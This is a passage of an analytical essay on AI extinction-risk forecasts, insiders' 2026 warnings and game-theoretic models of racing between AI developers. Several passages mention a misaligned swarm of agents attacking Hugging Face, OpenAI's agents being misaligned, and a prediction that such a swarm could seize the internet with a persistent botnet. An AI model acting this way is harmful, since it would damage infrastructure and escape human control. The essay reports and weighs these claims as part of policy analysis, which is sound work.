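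The participants were a small group who had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their average estimate before the talk was already three times that of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The study had no comparison group, participants answered minutes after hearing the speaker, and the speaker was a co-author. People who knew the arguments well were no more worried than newcomers before the talk and somewhat less worried than newcomers afterwards, which doesn't fit well with Field's findings. The newcomers' estimates rose by an average of 12 points in an hour, so they probably weren't firm beliefs to begin with.

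### The 2022 tournament

A track record might settle who is right if argument can't. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts and rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

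The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. These forecasts changed little after four months of discussion.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that forecasters looked for confirmation of what they already believed, because the outcomes would come too late to prove them wrong. Their evidence is that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. However, someone who honestly expects AI to be harmless now and lethal later would do the same. The strongest believers also expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were, which is harder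 to explain that way.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
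|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

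The experts' better record on AI does not establish that they deserve more trust about extinction, because they did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts were further off. Perhaps specialists tend to expect their own field to move fast, and in AI they happened to be less wrong.

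Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and there was some evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

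The correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views of long-run risk was close to zero, both for AI and for the other dangers. The results therefore don't favour the worried or the unworried, but there were only 38 questions, many of them about other subjects, so a modest link could easily have gone undetected.

People who underestimate AI progress may still be right that the danger is low, depending on their reasons. Some sceptics in the adversarial collaboration argued that 2100 was too early for AI to be so dangerous, and the surprises since then weaken that argument. But most of the group already expected very capable AI by 2100. Their other reasons, that people are hard to wipe out and would defend themselves, don't depend on how soon AI reaches milestones such as winning a mathematics medal.

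LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, may also be underestimating AI progress. In the round on AI research, the median forecasts for a hard programming benchmark were low, while the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. The institute mentioned the earlier underestimates when it published these forecasts, and it hopes to learn what the most accurate panellists believe about other topics. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier. More tournament questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave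 it 9%.

### Whether the numbers can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid destroying civilisation, even though it has never happened, because they have a well-tested theory of how asteroids move. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither a record of similar events nor a well-tested theory. Humanity has never built anything cleverer than itself, and the possible comparisons, with the fate of the mammoths or with the arrival of electricity, lead to opposite conclusions.

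Their remaining objection is that nobody can score such a forecast, a problem LEAP shares for its questions about 2100. Even repeated trials would help only if there were very many. If each trial carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, 300 in a row would still pass without one about 5% of the time, so it would take roughly 300 safe trials to rule out a 1% risk with the usual 95% confidence. The tournament also supports this objection, since skill on short-run questions has so far been no guide to whose long-run estimates to believe.

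The usual reply is that governments can't avoid making an estimate. A government that lets a company train a more powerful model is acting as if the risk were small enough to accept, or as if intervening wouldn't help. Not stating a probability only makes that judgment harder to criticise. *Big bang, low bar* adds that when a possible harm is extreme and leading scientists warn of it, the bar for taking the warning seriously should be low.

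This is right as far as it goes, but a decision implies only that the risk lies above or below some level. To see where that level might be, suppose that a measure would reduce the probability of extinction by a tenth of its value, and that governments would pay $1 million to save a life. With about 8 billion people alive, the most they should pay for the measure is

*probability × 0.1 × 8 billion × $1 million*

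That comes to $0.8 trillion if the probability is 0.1%, $8 trillion if it is 1%, and $80 trillion if it is 10%. The costs below are invented and include whatever people lose by getting the benefits of AI later.

| Measure | At 0.1% | At 1% | At 10% | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing and incident reports, $10 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.00125% |
| A moderate slowdown, $2 trillion | No | Yes | Yes | 0.25% |
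| A long halt, $30 trillion | No | No | Yes | 3.75% |

On these assumptions, the median sceptic (0.12%) and the median concerned participant (20%) should both want outside testing, and their disagreement about P(doom) would matter only if somebody proposed a slowdown. The tournament's median superforecaster (0.38%) and median AI expert (3%) should agree on all three measures, although their estimates differ eightfold. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same response, because both were "too damn high". The two estimates do call for the same response on the first two measures, but not on a long halt.

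The table counts only people alive today. Counting all future generations as well can make the stakes so large that almost any probability of catastrophe justifies almost any sacrifice to prevent it. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* advises against basing a decision on such totals without a trustworthy lower limit on the probability and a check for rival hypotheses with equally large stakes. No such limit exists for human extinction from AI, which is a good reason to leave the distant future out of this calculation.

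The assumption that each measure cuts the risk by a tenth matters as much as the probability. If a slowdown cut the risk by only a hundredth, it would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 2.5%. If it handed the lead to a more reckless developer, it could raise the risk, and then even someone who puts the risk at 10% should oppose it. Neither the tournament nor the adversarial collaboration produced an estimate of what a slowdown would achieve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a 20% chance of an event tells a decision-maker little about whether a particular action would change it. Forecasts of the risk with and without a specific law would be no easier to score, but they would help a government decide whether to pass it.

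## Warnings from inside the industry, and whether they serve its interests

The predictions that reached the most people in 2026 came from employees and heads of AI companies, in social media posts, essays and interviews. These people have seen systems that outsiders haven't, but most also earn their living from AI. Some critics therefore see their warnings as marketing, while others suspect that insiders understate the danger because they are so well paid.

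### From 2023 to the summer of 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of new technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major laboratory stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter, then announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement, which appears in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, includes no specific measures or deadline, so a company could sign it without changing its behavior.

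Dario Amodei published a 38-page warning in January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". By July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. They wanted the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", a request for the means to slow down rather than for an immediate slowdown.

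### What insiders said in September 2026

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He was 27 and had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. The first post had 169 million views within five days, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

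Coxon's argument was narrower than most of the headlines. As Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out, he did not call the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure they were under. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, had not absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he expected the pressure to lead to cut corners. He was hopeful about agreements between American laboratories. Preventing a global race, though, might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*

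In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was describing what his colleagues consider possible, and he gave no probability. The next day, Evan Hubinger estimated the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". In a follow-up post, reproduced in HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, so anyone who doubts that AI research will start to accelerate by itself has reason to doubt his estimate.

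Press reports soon confused the two men. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes Hubinger's figure to Coxon in the headline and gives an earlier date. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* presents Hubinger's estimate as assuming no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown. That condition isn't in Hubinger's post and seems to come from the 70% estimate by Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, objects to a subtler change, in which people repeat a warning that something "could" happen as though it gave a date.

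The 10% estimate attributed to Geoffrey Hinton has a similar history. On September 9, the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked him whether he agreed with Hubinger's estimate. He replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, and that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* has the full exchange. A later NDTV article presents the 10% as his own assertion, although the presenter had supplied the number.

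Paul Christiano warned the same week of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Chivers's article quoted him under a headline about human extinction, but a permanent loss of control over AI might not lead to extinction, and Christiano doesn't say in the quoted words whether he expects it to.

At the end of the month, the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with current and former staff of the leading laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, described the laboratories as racing each other "kind of blindfolded", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade admits that its sample is not representative. Smartmania reports that Palisade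 found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and that safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12, only one of them with someone from Anthropic. The videos are good evidence that such fears exist inside the companies, but they provide very little basis for estimating how common those fears are.

### Amodei's prediction and his three steps

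Amodei answered on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that the industry must improve its models more slowly. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a misaligned group of agents would do. He still thinks the 2023 pause letter made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

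He predicts that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a similar swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be a catastrophe by the $100 billion criterion that both the Forecasting Research Institute and the Delphi study use, even if nobody died, though it would be far less severe than extinction.

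The prediction is also about what a swarm could do if it were as misaligned as OpenAI's agents and much more capable, and Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026) rightly adds the condition "unless companies devoted more time to putting safeguards in place". If the internet is still working in October 2027, Amodei can credit better safeguards. Evaluators could more easily check the claim about capability, by testing such a swarm in a closed simulation.

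He proposes three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
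3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Amodei compares it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights his concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The second step needs help from governments, partly because competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law. On the third, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he supports restrictions on chip exports, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

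The day after the essay appeared, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him. They agree about the danger but propose different remedies. Coxon was prepared to consider a temporary ban on more capable models, while Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, Amodei (2026) went further towards regulation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for binding law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan for superintelligence doesn't contradict this position, but it shows how much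 the position depends on a belief that a plan will be found.

### Whether warnings are good for business

The simplest version of the marketing charge is that when a company warns that its product might end the world, it advertises how powerful the product is, which appeals to customers and investors. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, remarks that the danger has become urgent again just as AI companies prepare to sell shares to the public. Quartz had already described Amodei's January essay as partly "a positioning statement".

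The timing does fit, but the warnings also came two months after the Hugging Face attack, which would have alarmed sincere people at the same time. The content of the warnings is better evidence. Saying "Our model is so powerful that we guard it closely" flatters a company, but admitting "We do not yet have a plan" does not, and a marketing department is unlikely to have approved Hubinger's post. Anthropic's official response to Coxon, as paddo reports it, praised "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", a reassurance that a company trying to sell its product through fear would be unlikely to offer at that moment. Amodei's essays are closer to advertising, since they open with the diseases AI may cure and present Anthropic as the company that builds it carefully.

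The warning of "catastrophic or existential risks" in Anthropic's prospectus is poor evidence of whether anyone at the company believed it. American law requires companies that sell shares to disclose material risks, and investors can sue over an omission, so lawyers would have wanted the warning included in either case.

A second version of the charge is that warnings attract staff and capital. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Other companies then become more interested in the practice. Coxon was one such recruit, having moved from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to The Free Press Journal. That reputation hasn't kept investors away either. A reputation for taking the danger seriously therefore brings commercial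 benefits, but this doesn't establish that Anthropic warns people in order to get them. The benefit also depends on recruits continuing to believe the company, and Coxon stopped believing it after four months.

In the third version, regulatory capture, large companies frighten governments into passing rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Suppose audits and embedded evaluators cost a developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, and half for one with $100 million. A law can avoid this problem by exempting small developers, and Amodei's proposals are for frontier companies.

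A speed limit is harder to design fairly. Limiting how fast every company may improve its models keeps whoever is ahead when the law takes effect in the lead, whereas barring companies from going beyond a certain level of capability until they pass safety tests makes the leader wait while others catch up. In his September essay, Amodei writes of limits on the rate and says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is what a critic would expect a market leader to want. Of the three versions, this one has the most support in the proposals themselves. Lawmakers' wording of a speed limit therefore deserves close scrutiny, though a rule that favours Anthropic can still reduce the danger.

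### Critics with interests of their own

Yann LeCun has alleged regulatory capture for years. In October 2023 he accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting it, and of "massive corporate lobbying". He feared that governments would outlaw open models, which anyone can download and modify. At the time he worked for Meta, which was giving such models away, and he has since founded a company developing an alternative to language models.

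Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which sells AI chips and would lose sales in a slowdown. He said in Paris in June 2025 that Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denies having said that. In September 2026, a remark attributed to Huang calling Coxon's thread "outlandish" circulated, but paddo looked for an original source and couldn't find one.

Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That argument is about rivalry with China and doesn't address Coxon's fear that the winner would be unable to control what it had built. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold the country back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei's support for export controls gives that complaint some basis.

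LeCun, Huang and Trump gave up nothing by dismissing the warnings. If a financial or political interest were enough to discredit an opinion about AI risk, it would discredit theirs too.

### Whether money makes insiders understate the danger

Coxon made the opposite charge. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private. Employees who own shares in their company have a reason to do this, since a public panic could bring strict rules and lower the share price.

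Outsiders can't check private conversations, but there is some evidence of understatement in what the companies publish. METR, for example, complained that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated how fast research was accelerating.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, makes an observation that points the other way. People closest to the technology tend to become more concerned as they gain seniority, he said, according to Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. Senior staff usually own the most shares, so if money decided what people believed, they should be the calmest. (Anthropic's founders were worried about AI from the start, however, and a company like that may promote people who share the worry.)

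Money may have more influence on what insiders believe would happen if they stopped. Researchers who think AI could kill everyone can keep a well-paid and interesting job with a clear conscience if they also think that their own work makes things safer, or that somebody worse would take over if they left. Neel Nanda says he stays at Google DeepMind because he believes his work makes things safer. Coxon told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped Anthropic's staff to justify pushing ahead. Irving thinks that the companies exaggerate how far they depend on one another's cooperation, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". If Coxon and Irving are right, pay does much more to convince insiders that stopping would be useless than to lower their estimates of the risk.

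### What the speakers gave up

One way to distinguish sincere warnings from advertising is to ask whether the speaker gave up something that an advertiser would have kept. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of sincerely worried researchers would resign just before receiving their shares, but only 0.1% of those who wanted to promote the industry would. Someone who initially thought the two motives equally likely should become about 98% confident that a researcher who resigned was sincere. Staying is only weak evidence of insincerity. It should lower confidence in a researcher's sincerity from 50% to 49%, because most sincere researchers would also stay.

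| Speaker | Cost | Would a mere advertiser do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Company heads who signed the 2023 extinction statement | None | Yes |
| Musk, on the 2023 pause letter | None; he announced xAI within months | Yes |
| Signers of the July 2026 staff letter | Possible friction at work | Perhaps |
| Coxon | His job, and shares due in two months | Very unlikely |
| Hubinger | No known loss, but he embarrassed his employer before a share sale | Unlikely |
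| Christiano | None known | Perhaps |
| Hinton | None in 2026; he left Google in 2023 | Unlikely, as he had nothing to sell |
| Current employees in Palisade's interviews | Possible harm to their careers | Perhaps |
| OpenAI, which held back a model in September | Delayed sales | Perhaps |
| Amodei, September essay | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Perhaps |
| Amodei, November essay | First voluntary steps towards the rules he proposes | Perhaps, if a law would hurt rivals more |

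Coxon made the clearest sacrifice. Anthropic employees own no shares until they have stayed six months, and he left after four. He still has shares in OpenAI, so he would gain if his warnings made AI look powerful and valuable, although accusing a company of gambling with people's lives is a risky way to promote it. He also gained a worldwide audience, with a Wall Street Journal interview that appeared 18 minutes before his first post. Such preparation is normal for someone who leaves with a message, and it doesn't cancel out the shares he gave up.

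Holding back a product is a less reliable sign that a company's warnings are sincere than it looks, because a delay costs money only if the product was otherwise ready to sell. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, because of possible misuse, and received heavy press coverage for it.

The evidence on whether Amodei's warnings serve Anthropic's interests is mixed. Embedded evaluators are a real concession, because they can report things that Anthropic would rather leave out. The two coordination steps in his September essay place little burden on the company until rivals or governments act, and then they would burden its rivals too. In November he wrote that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following his proposed rules, without waiting for a law. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to stay true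 to its mission. The blogger thezvi, who wants much stronger measures, agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

### Why motive does not settle the question

Losing his shares is evidence that Coxon believes his forecast, but sincere people are often wrong. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, the security writer Hamiel (2026) calls the claim of imminent extinction "absolutely preposterous", but he blames the culture of the laboratories for making it seem normal rather than accusing Coxon of lying. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* likewise describes a small community whose members quote one another probabilities for things they have no method of estimating. Marcus thinks that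 Coxon exaggerates the timing but gives a plausible and disturbing account of how the two companies think.

A warning can be true even if it serves the interests of whoever gives it. In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont came to support international limits on CFCs, the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and stood to profit from selling substitutes. Its critics had good reason to distrust its motives, but the ozone layer was thinning, and scientists could measure it.

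A speaker's motive matters less when other people can check the claim. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, so nobody has to trust Amodei's account of it. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment about systems that don't exist yet, so anyone who adopts it is relying on his honesty and expertise. There is little reason to doubt his honesty. His expertise is in how AI systems come to have the wrong goals, but an estimate of human extinction also depends on epidemics, power grids and how governments behave in an emergency. Marcus complains that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields where they expect it to begin.

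## How competition leads a developer to accept a risk it believes in

A company can believe a warning about its own product and still speed up if it expects that slowing down would set it back a lot and make the world little safer, because its competitors would carry on. Employees of AI companies wrote in a July 2026 open letter, which the blogger Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research.

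Whether competitive pressure is a good reason for a company to keep developing AI depends on what it would lose in a catastrophe, how much its own speed adds to the danger, and what it expects its rivals to do. A simple game with invented numbers shows how these factors interact.

### A game with two firms

Two firms compete for a prize worth 100, which stands for everything a company would gain by building very powerful AI first. Each decides once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to be careful or fast. A catastrophe destroys the prize and causes each firm a further loss, *L*, in the same units. *L* covers whatever else the people in charge care about, such as the company's existing business, their own lives or everyone else's.

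| This firm | Its rival | Chance this firm wins | Risk of catastrophe | Expected value to this firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50% | 1% | 49.5 − 0.01*L* |
| Fast | Careful | 80% | 5% | 76 − 0.05*L* |
| Careful | Fast | 20% | 5% | 19 − 0.05*L* |
| Fast | Fast | 50% | 7% | 46.5 − 0.07*L* |

In the first row, the firm wins half the time and there is a 99% chance of no catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.99 × 0.5 × 100 = 49.5, minus 1% of *L*. The other rows work the same way.

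If the rival is careful, speeding up adds 26.5 to the firm's expected prize and four percentage points to the risk. The firm gains from this unless 0.04*L* exceeds 26.5, meaning *L* is above 662.5. If the rival is fast, speeding up adds 27.5 to the expected prize and only two points to the risk, so the firm gains from being careful only if *L* is above 1,375.

If *L* is below 662.5, each firm does better by being fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore speed up, and each still wins half the time, but the risk is seven times as high. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms would have been better off if both had been careful, even if *L* were zero.

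Between 662.5 and 1,375, a firm should match its rival, whether the rival is careful or fast. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but will each chase a hare if they doubt the others will stay. It is stable for both firms to be careful or for both to be fast, and which happens depends on whether they trust each other to be careful. Above 1,375, a firm should be careful even if its rival is fast.

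The first threshold is more than six times the value of the whole prize. A company that counted only money could hardly lose that much, since shareholders can't lose more than they own. Managers who considered only their shareholders' money would therefore be in the prisoner's dilemma. They might not be in it if they also gave much weight to their own survival or other people's.

### What a warning changes

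Suppose a study convinces both firms that every risk in the table is twice as high. The thresholds fall to 287.5 and 625. A firm with an *L* of 500, which used to speed up regardless, would now be careful if it trusted its rival. A firm with an *L* of 700 would be careful even if it didn't trust its rival.

Now suppose the study adds ten percentage points to every risk instead, because it has found dangers that neither firm's caution would reduce. The risk with two careful firms rises from 1% to 11%, much higher than in the first case. But the thresholds barely change, to 587.5 and 1,225, and the firm with an *L* of 500 still speeds up. Its decision depends on the risk its own speed adds, which hasn't changed. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for human extinction is a total, like the 11% here. By itself it gives Anthropic little reason to slow down, because it doesn't measure how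 much slowing down would reduce the risk.

In standard investment theory, a firm should wait when a mistake would be very costly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a disaster would hit every competitor no matter who caused it, a firm faces the same loss whether it waits or not, so the loss cancels out of its decision. In the two-firm game, this would happen if a single fast firm were enough to create the full 7% risk. Against a fast rival, a careful firm could then expect 18.6 − 0.07*L* and a fast one 46.5 − 0.07*L*, so caution would be the worse choice for any value of *L*. Two firms could still both be careful, but only by trusting each other. Exact cancellation is an extreme case, though, and the size of the catastrophe matters again if one firm's restraint would remove even part of the danger.

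A warning can also change *L*. Coxon complained that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. In this game, that means they act on too low an *L*. A researcher who already accepts a 10% figure in the abstract may behave differently after picturing her own family among the dead.

The effect on trust is harder to predict. A firm should be careful if it sees at least a 36% chance that its rival will be careful too when *L* is 1,000, or at least a 90% chance when *L* is 700. A joint statement could make each firm more confident that the other will be careful. Coxon's thread may have made them less confident, because each company learned from it that an insider considered the other irresponsible.

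### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Researchers studied this kind of race well before AI developers had much to compete for. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up, rather than choosing between only two speeds as in the two-firm game.

Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is called enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity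 of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, the best safety level follows from a simple balance. Giving up a small amount of safety raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. It also makes the team's own victory more dangerous, but that matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. Gain and loss are equal when

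*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

and the teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 1, each chooses 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. More rivals and more hostility make the race more dangerous, while a higher *μ* makes it safer, because skill then decides the race and there is less to gain from cutting corners.

The surprise is what happens when teams know more. The table applies the paper's formulas to a *μ* of 2.

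| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. In the model, when all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, so a team that sees a rival just behind it gives up nearly all its precautions. Teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If each team already knows its own capability, revealing the others' can raise or lower safety. It raises safety when skill matters little and enmity is low.

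Enmity is the two-firm game's *L* on a different scale. Converting the payoffs gives *e* = 100 / (100 + *L*), so the threshold of 662.5 corresponds to an enmity of about 0.13. A company leaves the prisoner's dilemma only if it sees a rival's safe success as almost as good as its own, compared with a disaster. That should not be hard for anyone who thinks the disaster is extinction, but it is harder for someone who expects the rival to abuse its victory.

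The percentages in the table are not forecasts. They are high partly because, in the model, a team can abandon every precaution at once and teams cannot respond to one another after they have chosen.

### When competitors can hold back

In 2019 Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield asked what would make AI developers more likely to cooperate on safety. They named five conditions: trust that the others will cooperate, large gains if everyone does, a small loss for a firm that cooperates alone, a small advantage for a firm that exploits another's cooperation, and a bad outcome if nobody cooperates. The last four are the four rows of the two-firm game, and the first, trust, determines the outcome of a stag hunt. A policy can target any of the five. For example, insurance could compensate a careful firm for sales lost to a fast rival.

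A newer model allows competitors to react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle, a disaster may strike at any time, and it becomes more likely as the gap grows. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms care only about profits, so their *L* from the earlier game is zero.

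Even these firms hold back when the risk is high. Racing is then no longer stable, so the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. When the risk is low, they race. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist, as in a stag hunt.

The risk has to be quite high, however. Starting level with each other at the limit of what is safe, the two firms would do better by pacing together than by racing together only if the danger from racing exceeds

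(1 − *speed of safety research*) × *growth of profits when both race*

where full speed counts as 1. If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half of full speed, the danger has to be above 10% a year. Hubinger's figure, spread evenly over a decade, is close to 1% a year. On these invented growth rates, two companies that cared only about profit could accept his warning in full and still prefer to race. Fudenberg and Koh point out that any concern for the rest of society would make pacing easier. Faster safety research helps as well, because it makes the wait shorter, although it never removes the possibility that both firms race.

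Their finding on secrecy seems to contradict the 2013 result. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a cheat can build a large lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge of rivals' progress is dangerous because teams choose once and can use it only to decide how many corners to cut. When firms keep adjusting, they can also use it to respond to cheating, which makes cheating less attractive. AI developers do keep adjusting, so the newer model seems the better guide on this point. It supports Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators at every frontier developer, as long as competitors learn what the evaluators find.

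Adding firms usually increases the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which an industry with fixed total resources spends a larger share of them on speed when they are divided among more firms. Experts in the Delphi study who rated competition as a risk in its own right expected a similar effect.

### Anthropic's change of policy

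These models predict that a developer worried about catastrophe will promise restraint only if its rivals are restrained too, which can be tested against public documents. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote something close to this conditional promise.

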